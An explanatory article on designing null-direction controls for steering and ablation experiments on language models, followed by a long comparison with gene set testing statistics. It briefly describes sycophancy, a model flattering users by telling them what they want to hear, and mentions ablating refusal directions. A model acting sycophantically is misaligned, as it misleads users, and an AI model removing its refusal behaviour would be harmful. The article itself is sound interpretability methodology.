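# Choosing null directions for steering and ablation tests

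## What a null direction has to rule out

Null directions are the controls in steering and ablation tests on language models. In these tests, a researcher picks a direction in the model's internal state that seems to represent something, such as flattery or refusal, then adds or removes it while the model runs and observes how the output changes. This is the target direction. To check whether the output changed because of what the target direction represents, the researcher repeats the intervention with other directions, the null directions, which show what effect to expect if it didn't.

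### Activations, steering and ablation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activations. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. The running sum, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B, two of the models that Raj steered in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026).

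Write the list as a vector h. A direction is then a vector v of length 1 in the same space. Steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + cv

The coefficient c sets how hard the push is and, through its sign, which way it goes. Ablation removes whatever part of h lies along v, its projection on v, as in the refusal experiments of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026):

h′ = h − (h·v)v

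If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with c = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to induce a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence on whether it is necessary.

Directions mostly come from one of two places. The simpler is a difference of means: collect prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't, average the activations over each set, and subtract. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, does this with matched pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter picks the answer that shows the behaviour and the other picks its opposite.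 With a⁺ and a⁻ for the activations at those two letters, the CAA vector is the average of a⁺ − a⁻ over all n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Researchers usually rescale the result to a standard length before they add it.

The other source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a much larger set. Researchers use SAEs because of a hypothesis called superposition, which Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving them directions in activation space. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. An SAE feature has a fixed direction and, at each token, a strength that is usually zero. Training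 does not assign meanings to the features, so researchers label them afterwards from the text on which they are active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), for example, labels a feature with the next token most over-represented among its activations. Ablating an SAE feature means subtracting its contribution (strength times direction) from the residual stream. This differs slightly from the projection formula because it changes nothing at tokens where the feature is inactive.

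### Null hypotheses, p-values and exchangeability

Suppose a researcher steers a model with a target direction and, separately, with each of 19 null directions, and records how much each one changes some score. The null hypothesis, which the researcher hopes to reject, is that the target is the same kind of direction as the other 19. If that is true, each of the 20 directions is equally likely to have the largest effect, so the target has a 1 in 20 chance of having it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. So if the target has the largest effect, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If two null directions have larger effects than the target, the p-value is 3/20.

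The argument depends on the phrase "equally likely", which is justified by an assumption called exchangeability. Under this assumption, if the null hypothesis holds, swapping the items (here, moving the name "target" to another of the twenty directions) doesn't change the distribution of the data. The same reasoning applies to labels on examples, such as labels that mark one answer in a pair as the flattering one.

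Exchangeability is easy to break. If the researcher steers more strongly with the target than with the null directions, the target may well rank first, and the calculation will still give a p-value of 0.05, but that value is meaningless. Selection also breaks exchangeability, but it is harder to notice. A steering vector is often chosen by searching over layers and token positions, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers who choose by hand often take the candidate with the strongest or most interpretable effect. If the null directions never went through such a search, the comparison favors the target.

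A valid p-value can only justify rejecting the null hypothesis that the comparison tests. If a target direction beats 19 arbitrary directions, for example, that is evidence only that it does better than arbitrary directions. Null directions therefore come in several kinds. They can be drawn from the whole activation space, drawn from the part of it that activations mostly occupy, matched to the target on some measured quantity, or built from shuffled labels using the same method as the target.

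### Rival explanations for one result

A 2023 post, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, makes a good test case. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The post took 5,000 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to opinion questions, averaged the differences between their activations at layer 29 of Llama 2 7B, and used the resulting vector to steer the model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Adding the vector lowered the score and subtracting it raised it. With the vector added, the model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you, but with it subtracted, the model answered that you would be fine. Panickssery and colleagues later also saw a small improvement on TruthfulQA when they subtracted a sycophancy vector.

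Flattery about opinions and falsehood about facts may share a direction in the model, as the post suggests, but at least five other explanations, some of them more mundane, also predict a change in the score.

A steering vector's effect may come only from its size, not its direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with ten random vectors. They measured how strongly each model preferred the answer that agrees with the user, as a difference of log-probabilities. In Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors barely changed this preference (−0.15 on average). In Qwen 3 32B, they were mainly testing role vectors, which are directions for critical roles such as Skeptic and Judge, taken from a general library rather than derived from sycophancy data. At the coefficient used for the role vectors, random vectors lowered the preference by 0.76 on average,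 with a standard deviation of 0.91 across vectors. The role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. The average random vector therefore had between a third and a half of a role vector's effect, so the Qwen result would have looked considerably stronger than it was without the random vectors for comparison.

A null direction also has to rule out general disruption, because two vectors of equal length can damage a model by very different amounts. Qwen gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time before steering. The test offers two options, so a vector that simply broke the model would lower that rate to about 50%, which would look like a 34-point reduction in sycophancy even if the vector were unrelated to it. Kelkar and colleagues saw breakage at high coefficients, where one vector made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" in a loop. Milder disruption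 may also raise TruthfulQA scores, since a model whose usual answer is a popular error can gain points by giving that answer less often. Researchers can equalise the dose (how strongly an intervention disturbs the model) by adjusting each direction's coefficient until all the directions change predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) did this in *STEERCHECK* with an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, and random directions still produced 26.5% of its effect on average.

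An effect may also come from the geometry of activations. Much of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few dimensions, and later layers may respond to almost any push along those. A direction drawn from the whole space lies mostly outside them. When Luo and colleagues drew arbitrary directions from the eight dimensions of greatest variation, one in twenty had at least nine-tenths of the target's effect. A commenter on the 2023 post had a similar suspicion and proposed comparing the sycophancy vector with vectors for unrelated contrasts such as love/hate or big/small. TruthfulQA questions often have two salient answers, what people say and the literal truth, and perhaps any meaningful push moves the model from one to the other.

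The procedure used to build a steering vector can itself produce an effect. In CAA, every pair contrasts an activation at the letter A with one at the letter B, whatever the question is about, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. Averaging over pairs with the letters in both arrangements cancels most of this difference, though perhaps not all. A vector built by the same recipe for no particular behaviour might therefore still shift the odds between A and B, which is what a multiple-choice test measures. Kelkar and colleagues presented every question in both answer orders because Gemma had a 93% bias towards option A.

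Last, the vector may act through a concept that is only correlated with sycophancy. Another commenter on the 2023 post asked whether it just changes how much the model relies on the earlier part of the conversation, where the user's views appear. The author thought this unlikely, because the vector had a large negative dot product with tokens such as "truth" and "honesty" and a large positive one with "agree". These dot products are some evidence, but they don't settle what the vector does when added. Luo and colleagues tested a different candidate, plain opposition to the user. They wrote 64 facts into mirrored prompts, with the user wrong in one version and right in the other, and scored two models in two ways. Steering raised the score in all four cases when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like contrariness than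 honesty.

This last explanation is the hardest to rule out with null directions. Shuffling the labels destroys their link to both sycophancy and its companion concept, so a target direction that beats shuffled-label directions could owe its effect to either concept. In this case, the mirrored prompts distinguished between the two.

The same rival explanations apply to ablation. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical information from the language model BERT by projecting out every direction from which a linear classifier could read it, then checked whether BERT could still predict words. Removing dependency labels (which word is the subject of which verb, and so on) took 738 directions and cut accuracy from 94% to 7%. Removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so most of the drop could have come from removing that many directions, whichever they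 were. The comparison was more informative for named entities, where the removal took only 133 directions. Accuracy fell by about 11 points with the targeted removal and by 1.4 with the random one. Random removal can also do more harm than targeted removal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that this happened in two of three cases with the 2020 method, but not with two more precise removal methods.

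### Two meanings of "specific"

Researchers who have dealt with these rival explanations often call their effect "specific", which has two senses in this literature. It can mean that other directions under the same intervention would not have produced the effect, which Luo and colleagues call attribution specificity. It can also mean that the direction affects only the behaviour being studied. Goyal and Daumé use the word this way in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, where they ask whether steering preserves general abilities, closely related behaviours, and those related behaviours under attack. Null directions test attribution specificity, while testing for side effects requires measuring other behaviours.

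An intervention's effect can be specific to its direction without being free of side effects, and the reverse is also possible. Raj compared CAA vectors for seven behaviours with three sets of null directions, at 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. The CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the null directions had effects near zero, which is strong evidence that the effect depended on the specific direction. Yet under a subset of the same interventions, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 percentage points on average, though the drop was within the margin of error in most individual conditions. Conversely, a small intervention that changed a few borderline answers on one test and nothing else would have no side effects, even if any direction could have produced the same change.

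Some experiments measure both side effects and attribution. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tests for side effects by checking whether ablating each SAE feature hurts prediction of the feature's own concept more than prediction elsewhere. It tests attribution by measuring how often control features with matched activity pass the same test on the same concepts. The labelled features passed 45% of the time and the controls 0.5%, so the labels carry real information, but more than half of the labelled features still failed.

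Attribution specificity is also weaker than its name suggests. Raj points out that a direction can beat every control without being the model's unique representation of the behaviour. The role vectors of Kelkar and colleagues were nearly orthogonal to a CAA sycophancy vector (absolute cosine similarity below 0.17), yet the critical ones achieved on average 68% of its effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Saying that an effect needs a particular direction can therefore mean only that the null directions in the comparison would not have done as well.

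## How gene set testing separated two null hypotheses

A direction can have an effect without having more effect than other directions, so the two claims need separate tests. Statisticians debated this distinction in the 2000s in genetics, over gene set testing. A researcher measures thousands of genes in two groups of subjects and wants to know whether a predefined set of genes, as a whole, is related to the difference between the groups. The researcher can compare the set with other genes, which is like comparing a target direction with other directions, or shuffle the subjects' group labels, which is like rebuilding a direction from shuffled labels.

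### Why researchers test sets of genes

A gene's expression is how actively cells are using it. A microarray measures the expression of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, so an experiment with 10,000 genes and ten ill and ten healthy subjects yields a table with 10,000 rows, one per gene, and 20 columns, one per subject. For each gene, a standard test such as the t-test compares the ill subjects with the healthy ones and gives a p-value. A gene is differentially expressed if its average expression really differs between the two groups.

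Testing genes one at a time often fails to give useful results. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, compared two lung cancer studies. They listed the 100 genes most correlated with a poor outcome in each study, and only 12 genes were on both lists. They also note that a 20% rise in every gene of a metabolic pathway may matter more than a twenty-fold rise in one gene, even if no single gene in the pathway stands out from the noise. Researchers therefore take sets from databases such as Gene Ontology, which groups genes by function, and test each set as a unit.

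By the mid-2000s there were many gene set tests. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, sorted them by their null hypothesis and their method of computing the p-value.

### The two null hypotheses

Let G be the gene set, Gᶜ all the other genes in the experiment, and π the proportion of genes that are differentially expressed.

- Self-contained null hypothesis: π(G) = 0. No gene in the set is differentially expressed.
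- Competitive null hypothesis: π(G) ≤ π(Gᶜ). Differentially expressed genes are no more common inside the set than outside it.

If the self-contained hypothesis is true, the competitive one is too, because a set with no differentially expressed genes can't have a higher proportion of them than the genes outside it. So evidence against the competitive hypothesis is also evidence against the self-contained one, but the reverse doesn't hold. The two are equivalent only if no gene outside the set is differentially expressed, which Goeman and Bühlmann call highly unrealistic.

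Both hypotheses are about true differences in expression, which nobody observes directly, so a test has to use genes that appear differentially expressed, usually because their p-values fall below a cutoff.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 genes have p-values below 0.05, and a set of 50 genes contains 12 of them.

| | p below 0.05 | p of 0.05 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 12 | 38 | 50 |
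| Outside the set | 988 | 8,962 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The most popular method at the time, the over-representation test, compares the two rows. One gene in ten is on the list of 1,000, so 50 genes picked at random should include about 5 of them. The probability of getting 12 or more is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(1000, k) · C(9000, 50 − k) / C(10000, 50), summed over k from 12 to 50,

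where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This comes to about 0.003, so the set contains more of these genes than a random draw would plausibly give. The test is competitive, because the expected count of 5 comes from the other genes.

Goeman and Bühlmann also describe a self-contained counterpart, which uses only the top row. If no gene in the set is differentially expressed, each still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so the expected number of such p-values is 2.5. The probability of getting 12 or more is about 0.000005.

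Both tests reject here, but if the set had 6 such genes instead of 12, only the self-contained test would reject. Its p-value would be about 0.04, because 6 is well above the 2.5 expected under its null. The competitive p-value would be about 0.38, because a random set would contain about 5 such genes. The set probably contains differentially expressed genes, but so would almost any other set of 50 from this experiment.

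### Shuffling genes or shuffling labels

Both calculations treat the 50 genes as independent. Whether that is reasonable depends on what varies at random in the experiment, which is the subject of Goeman and Bühlmann's other distinction.

In gene sampling, the gene is the unit. The over-representation formula gives the same answer as repeatedly shuffling which genes belong to the set and counting how often the shuffled set contains 12 or more genes from the list. The subjects and their measurements stay fixed. In subject sampling, the set stays fixed and the researcher shuffles the group labels, so some ill subjects count as healthy and some healthy subjects count as ill. After each shuffle, the researcher recalculates every gene's p-value and counts how many of the 50 fall below 0.05. The p-value for the set is the share of shuffles in which that count is at least 12.

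Shuffling labels and shuffling genes rely on different exchangeability assumptions. Shuffling labels is valid if, under the null hypothesis, a subject's label is unrelated to their gene expression. Shuffling genes requires the genes to be interchangeable, which they rarely are. Genes in a set tend to work together, so their expression is correlated across subjects, and ignoring this can greatly increase false positives. Shuffling labels preserves these correlations because it keeps each subject's measurements together.

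The p-values also mean different things. A p-value describes what would happen if the experiment were repeated. Under subject sampling, a repetition uses new subjects and the same genes, which is how biologists repeat experiments, while under gene sampling it uses new genes and the same subjects, which nobody does. The sample size is also different, with 20 subjects under subject sampling and 10,000 genes under gene sampling.

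Goeman and Bühlmann illustrate this with a gene-sampling method by Breitling and colleagues, who said in 2004 that it could give statistically meaningful results without any experimental replication, even from a single array comparing two samples. Goeman and Bühlmann reply that a significant result would only show that the genes in the set differ consistently between those two subjects, not whether they would differ between another pair. Steering tests have the same limitation. A researcher who compares a target direction with 1,000 null directions on 20 prompts has learned a lot about those 20 prompts, but the number of directions doesn't make up for the small number of prompts.

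### GSEA, a hybrid

Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), the method of Subramanian and colleagues, avoids the cutoff that the over-representation test needs. It uses the whole ranked list of genes, in six steps:

1. Rank all N genes by how strongly their expression correlates with the group label, from most positive to most negative.
2. Go down the list with a running sum that starts at zero. At a gene in the set, add |r|/R, where r is that gene's correlation and R is the total of |r| over the set. At a gene outside the set, subtract 1/(N − n), where n is the size of the set.
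3. Take the running sum's largest deviation from zero. This is the enrichment score.
4. Shuffle the group labels, rank the genes again and recompute the score. Repeat 1,000 times.
5. Compare the real score with the shuffled scores of the same sign to get a p-value.
6. When testing many sets, divide each score by the average of the set's own shuffled scores of the same sign, then estimate what share of the reported sets are false positives (the false discovery rate).

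For example, if six genes have correlations 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.7, and a set contains the first and third, then R is 1. The running sum rises by 0.6 at the first gene and by 0.4 at the third, and falls by 0.25 at each of the other four. Its values are 0.6, 0.35, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the enrichment score is 0.75. The running sum would stay close to zero for a set whose genes were spread evenly through a long list.

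Subramanian and colleagues introduced the weighting by |r| to correct a problem in an earlier version of GSEA. In that version, every gene in the set added the same amount to the score, so sets bunched in the middle of the list could score well even though their genes had little to do with the group label. The weights raised the p-value for one such set from 0.023 to 0.54.

GSEA can detect differences that a cutoff misses. In muscle samples, genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells use oxygen to get energy, were on average only 20% less active in people with diabetes than in people without it. The over-representation approach gave this set a p-value of 0.08 and a false discovery rate of 0.50, while GSEA gave 0.008 and 0.04.

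The method is a hybrid because it combines a competitive score with a p-value computed under a different null hypothesis. The score is competitive because genes outside the set produce every downward step, so it depends on where those genes rank. But shuffling the labels breaks their connection to every gene, in the set or outside it. The shuffled scores therefore show what to expect if no gene is differentially expressed, that is, if π(G) and π(Gᶜ) are both zero. Goeman and Bühlmann call this the complete null hypothesis. It is a special case of the competitive hypothesis, so a p-value that is valid under it may not be valid when many genes outside the set are differentially expressed.

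| Method | Does the statistic use genes outside the set? | Basis of the p-value | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-representation test | Yes | Shuffling genes | Competitive |
| Binomial count in the set | No | Formula for independent genes | Self-contained |
| Count in the set, labels shuffled | No | Shuffling labels | Self-contained |
| GSEA | Yes | Shuffling labels | No gene anywhere is differentially expressed |

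In *Discovering statistically significant pathways in expression profiling studies* (2005), Tian, Greenberg and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch in the earlier version of GSEA. They argued that it reduces power, the ability to detect real effects, because the score suits one hypothesis and the shuffling suits another. When they reanalysed the diabetes data, they found eight gene sets significant at the 0.05 level after correcting for multiple tests. With a standardised version of GSEA's score, no set was significant even at the 0.1 level.

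Efron and Tibshirani (2007), in *On testing the significance of sets of genes*, view the hybrid more favorably. They think a good method should compare a gene set with both shuffled labels and randomly chosen genes, and they credit GSEA with doing something like this implicitly. Debrabant later proved that GSEA does test the competitive hypothesis, but only under restrictive assumptions.

Sample size sometimes determines whether researchers shuffle labels or genes. With three subjects per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't go below 0.05. Subramanian and colleagues allow researchers with few samples to shuffle genes instead, but warn that this ignores correlations between genes and may produce false positives. A study of rectal cancer, *Tumor Vessel Normalization via PFKFB3 Inhibition Alleviates Hypoxia and Increases Tumor Necrosis*, shuffled genes because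 it had fewer than seven samples per condition. Shuffling genes instead of labels changes the null hypothesis, even though it looks like a technical setting in the software.

### The case for each hypothesis

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests with subject sampling, mainly because these tests match the experiment that biologists ran, so the p-values are valid and easy to interpret. They also want set tests to agree with single-gene tests. For a set of one gene, a self-contained test gives the same result as the ordinary test of that gene, but a competitive test doesn't. In the worked example, one gene in ten is on the list, so a one-gene set whose member is on the list gets a competitive p-value of 0.1, even if that gene's own p-value is one in a billion. A competitive test also can't be applied to the set of all genes, because there are no other genes to compare it with.

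Self-contained tests also have more power, but critics consider this a fault because a single differentially expressed gene makes the null hypothesis false for the whole set, however large. When researchers compare cancerous with normal tissue, so many genes differ that they may not expect the null hypothesis to hold for any set, so they learn little from rejecting it.

Efron and Tibshirani simulated 1,000 genes in 50 sets of 20, measured in 25 treated and 25 untreated samples. In every set, they raised the expression of ten genes in the treated samples. All 50 sets looked significant when compared with shuffled labels, but none did when compared with sets of randomly chosen genes. Both results are right, because every set contained real differences but no set had more of them than the others.

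They found the same thing in real data from breast cancer patients, using 129 sets of 25 randomly chosen genes. After a standard correction for multiple testing, 113 of the sets still counted as "enriched" in the comparison with shuffled labels. A biologist who took "enriched" to mean "unusually affected" would have been wrong about all 113, because the sets were random.

Steering resembles the cancer example because a hard enough push along almost any direction changes a model's output, as the random vectors in Qwen 3 32B did. Rejecting the hypothesis of no effect may therefore reveal little about the target direction. This favors competitive comparisons, which can show whether the target's effect stands out from those of other directions.

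The result of a competitive comparison depends on the competitors. Damian and Gorfine, early critics of GSEA, described a hypothetical experiment in which they deleted almost half of the genes, all from the bottom of the ranking. The enrichment score of one set fell, although nothing about its own genes had changed. Mootha, Daly and colleagues (2004), in their *Reply to "Statistical concerns about the GSEA procedure"*, answered that the score should fall, because deleting the lower genes had left the set at the bottom of the list. The reply is fair, but it implies that a competitive result holds only for a particular pool of competitors. A researcher who fills the pool with weak null directions can make a mediocre target direction look impressive.

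Goeman and Bühlmann add that the competitive hypothesis is hard to test properly, because it fits naturally with gene sampling, while valid p-values come easily only from subject sampling. They still accept that the choice between the hypotheses should depend on what each would mean biologically, and that the competitive one is sometimes more relevant.

### One hypothesis with an adjustable threshold

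Thirteen years later, Ebrahimpoor, Spitali and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous enrichment analysis of all possible gene-sets*, with Goeman among them, proposed a single hypothesis that covers both:

π(G) ≤ c

This is the self-contained hypothesis when c = 0, and the competitive one when c equals the proportion of differentially expressed genes in the whole experiment. The competitive case works because the overall proportion is a weighted average of the proportions inside and outside the set, so a set that exceeds the outside proportion also exceeds the overall one. Researchers can also choose other values of c, such as 0.5 if they only care about sets in which most genes differ.

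To test the hypothesis, the method computes a lower bound on π(G). It starts from the Simes test, a self-contained test that combines the p-values of a set of n genes. The Simes test rejects the set at level α if, for some i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/n. The method then applies a stricter rule called closed testing, which rejects a set only if the Simes test rejects that set and every larger set containing it. This limits false rejections across all possible sets at once, because the method can reject a set of unaffected genes only if the Simes test also rejects the set of all unaffected genes, and the probability of that is at most α.

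The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose the method rejects every subset of 41 genes from a set of 50. Each of those subsets must contain a differentially expressed gene. If the set had only 9 such genes, the other 41 would form a subset with none. The set must therefore have at least 10, so π(G) is at least 20%. The method rejects the hypothesis for every c below that bound. Because the guarantee covers all sets and thresholds together, researchers can choose both after looking at the data.

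Ebrahimpoor and colleagues tried this on 13,985 genes from mice with a form of muscular dystrophy. They estimated that 23.5% of the genes were differentially expressed. Of 209 gene sets from the database WikiPathways, 169 were significant with c = 0, which made it hard to pick out the important ones. Only 11 were significant with c = 0.235. One of these was a set of genes related to oxidative damage, a known feature of the disease. At least 10 of the set's 37 measured genes (27%) were differentially expressed.

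The method doesn't require independent genes, but it does require the Simes test to be valid, and too many negative correlations between p-values can make it invalid. In simulations, the method had similar power to the over-representation test when researchers tested about 12,000 sets, but the over-representation test does better with only a few candidate sets. For competitive testing, researchers must also use an estimate of the true overall proportion, which is unknown, and Ebrahimpoor and colleagues found that error control could fail when genes in the set were much more strongly correlated than genes outside it.

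They also concede that nobody can strictly reject the competitive hypothesis as Goeman and Bühlmann defined it, because every gene outside the set might have a difference too small for the experiment to detect. In that case π(Gᶜ) would be 1, and no set could exceed it. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because the researcher only has to show that enough genes in the set differ, and doesn't have to prove that some gene outside it has no difference. Steering tests can also avoid it by comparing the sizes of effects instead of counting how many directions have any effect.

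## What went wrong in gene set testing, and the repairs

Statisticians have measured how often gene set tests mislead, mostly by running them on data known to contain no real effects. Tests that shuffle genes can give false positives many times more often than their p-values imply. Tests that shuffle labels usually have accurate p-values, but in some datasets they reject the null hypothesis for every set, including sets of random genes.

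### Correlated genes

A competitive test often compares the average statistic of the genes in a set with the average outside it. Let z₁, …, z_m be the statistics of the m genes in the set, each with variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

Var(z̄) = [m + m(m − 1)ρ] / m² = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

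For independent genes, the variance would be 1/m. A correlation of ρ between genes multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the variance inflation factor. Shuffling genes doesn't account for this factor, because the genes in a random set are mostly unrelated.

For 100 genes with a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the average has √5.95 = 2.44 times the standard error that the test assumes. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the average is more than 1.96 assumed standard errors from its expected value. That is 0.80 true standard errors, and a normal variable is at least that far from its mean 42% of the time.

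Simulations in *Camera* (Wu and Smyth, 2012) agree with this calculation. They covered 10,000 experiments, each with 10,000 genes, two groups of four samples and no differentially expressed genes. The 100 genes in the tested set had a correlation of 0.05 with each other, and the other genes were uncorrelated. Four existing competitive tests rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level in 37% to 42% of the experiments.

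Correlations of this size are common in real gene sets. Wu and Smyth examined about 3,300 published sets in 94 breast tumours, and 96% had a positive average correlation even after they removed differences between tumour subtypes. In stem cells from genetically identical mice, nearly half of the sets still had an inflation factor significantly above 1. Large sets are affected most. One signature of basal-like breast cancer has 580 genes with an average correlation of 0.039, which gives a factor of about 24. At that factor, a nominal 5% test would give a false positive 69% of the time.

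Some tests are less sensitive. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated the over-representation test, which counts the genes whose p-values fall below a cutoff. They used 20 subjects in two groups and 100 sets of 100 genes, with no real differences between the groups, and tested 500,000 sets for each correlation.

| Correlation within the set | Rejected at the 5% level | Rejected at the 0.1% level | Rejected at the one-in-a-million level |
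|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.06% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |

A correlation of 0.1 has almost no effect on this test, probably because the test ignores the sign of each gene's effect. If a chance fluctuation pushes the whole set upwards, more genes cross the upper cutoff but fewer cross the lower one, so the count barely changes. The average of signed statistics, however, shifts with the set. Stronger correlations distort very small p-values the most, and researchers rely on these when they test thousands of sets and correct for multiple testing. At a correlation of 0.5, a result that should occur once in a million tests occurs about once in 55.

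### CAMERA

Wu and Smyth's repair, CAMERA, estimates the inflation factor and puts it into the test. It first removes the differences between experimental groups, so that only the variation between replicates remains, and then calculates the average correlation between the genes in the set. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the resulting statistic as

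T = δ / (s √(VIF/m + 1/(p − m)))

where δ is the average inside the set minus the average outside, s is the pooled standard deviation, VIF is the inflation factor and p is the total number of genes. Suppose δ is 0.3 and s is 1, for a set of 100 genes out of 10,000. Without the correction, T is 3.0, which looks like strong evidence. With a factor of 5.95, it is 1.2.

In the simulation where the older tests rejected about 40% of the time, CAMERA rejected 4.8% of the time. It also kept most of its power. In one scenario with independent genes, where the older tests had no disadvantage, they detected a small shift in the whole set 71% to 72% of the time, and CAMERA detected it about 70% of the time. Those rates were with a third group of 22 samples to help estimate the correlation. With only the two groups of four samples, CAMERA's rate fell to 59%.

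*Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* found a similar trade-off in real data. In seven datasets, a test that assumed independent genes picked out both a truly affected gene set and one that was a technical artefact. CAMERA removed the artefact in all seven but missed the truly affected set in two.

Wu and Smyth later changed the software's default from estimating each set's correlation to using a preset value. The documentation, RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, recommends a small value such as 0.01 and describes it as a compromise between strict error control and rankings that biologists can interpret. If the true correlation in a set of 100 genes is 0.05, a preset of 0.01 gives a variance inflation factor of 1.99 instead of 5.95, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 26% of the time. To check how much the preset matters,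 *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* ran CAMERA on three diabetes datasets with presets of 0.01 and 0.05 and with estimated correlations.

### When random genes predict survival

Shuffling labels avoids the correlation problem. Liu, Dinu and colleagues ran three self-contained tests on simulated data with no group differences (*Comparative evaluation of gene-set analysis methods*, 2007). With shuffled labels, all three gave false positives 4% to 6% of the time, even when some genes had correlations of 0.9. But when they compared two types of leukaemia, all three tests gave every gene set a p-value below 0.001, which they thought was unlikely to be biologically meaningful.

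Cancer researchers had often studied a mechanism in cells or animals, derived a signature (a list of genes whose expression tracks the mechanism) and shown that the signature predicted how long patients lived. They then concluded that the mechanism mattered in human cancer. The survival test is self-contained, since its null hypothesis is that the signature has no association with survival.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, applied the same test to signatures unrelated to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the location of skin cells on the body, and one from the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three predicted survival among 295 breast cancer patients. At the 5% level, so did 67% of 1,890 signatures from a general database. When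 Venet and colleagues replaced each of those 1,890 signatures with the same number of random genes, the figure rose to 77%.

They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Of the 47, 42 predicted survival, but only about 40% did better than 95% of the random signatures, and 11 did worse than the median one. Larger random signatures were much more likely to be significantly associated with survival. Over 90% of those with more than 100 genes were, including all of those at the two largest sizes (714 and 1,345 genes).

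The random signatures did predict survival, so these p-values were not wrong. Most of the signatures predicted it through proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. Venet and colleagues built a proliferation index from the 131 genes that most closely follow PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in healthy tissue. In the tumours, 58% of all genes correlated with this index, so almost any large set of genes contained some information about it. Adjusting the data for the index removed nearly all of the association with survival from most of the published signatures. Adjusting for an index shuffled among patients had no such effect, which showed that the adjustment hadn't just damaged the data. Removing known cell-cycle genes from a signature didn't remove the information about proliferation, because too many other genes carried it.

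Critics have disputed how widely this result applies. *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* argues that the three unrelated signatures had fairly weak effects, that the test counted associations in either direction, and that a random signature should fail in a second group of patients. The first two points are reasonable, but the third is doubtful. Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison in a second cohort, and only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. Random signatures should also carry over to new patients if they work through proliferation.

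*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* found that most random signatures are no longer significant when tested with an empirical p-value. If the empirical p-value is a signature's rank among random signatures, this has to be true, since only 5% of them can be in the top 5%. The result is a good reason to use the competitive comparison that Venet and colleagues recommended, but it doesn't support the signatures that failed that comparison.

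### Wrong backgrounds and unmatched genes

A common mistake in competitive tests is to compare a set with genes that the experiment could never have detected. In the earlier example, 6 of the set's 50 genes were on the list of 1,000, and comparing the set with the 10,000 genes in the experiment gave a p-value of 0.38. If a researcher compares it with a database of 20,000 genes instead, half of which are inactive in the tissue, the p-value falls to about 0.04. This happens because a random set of 50 genes from the database contains 2.5 listed genes on average, rather than 5. The set looks enriched only because its genes are active in this tissue.

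Researchers can prevent this by removing undetectable genes from the background before the test. Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, warn that the choice of background can change the results of the over-representation test.

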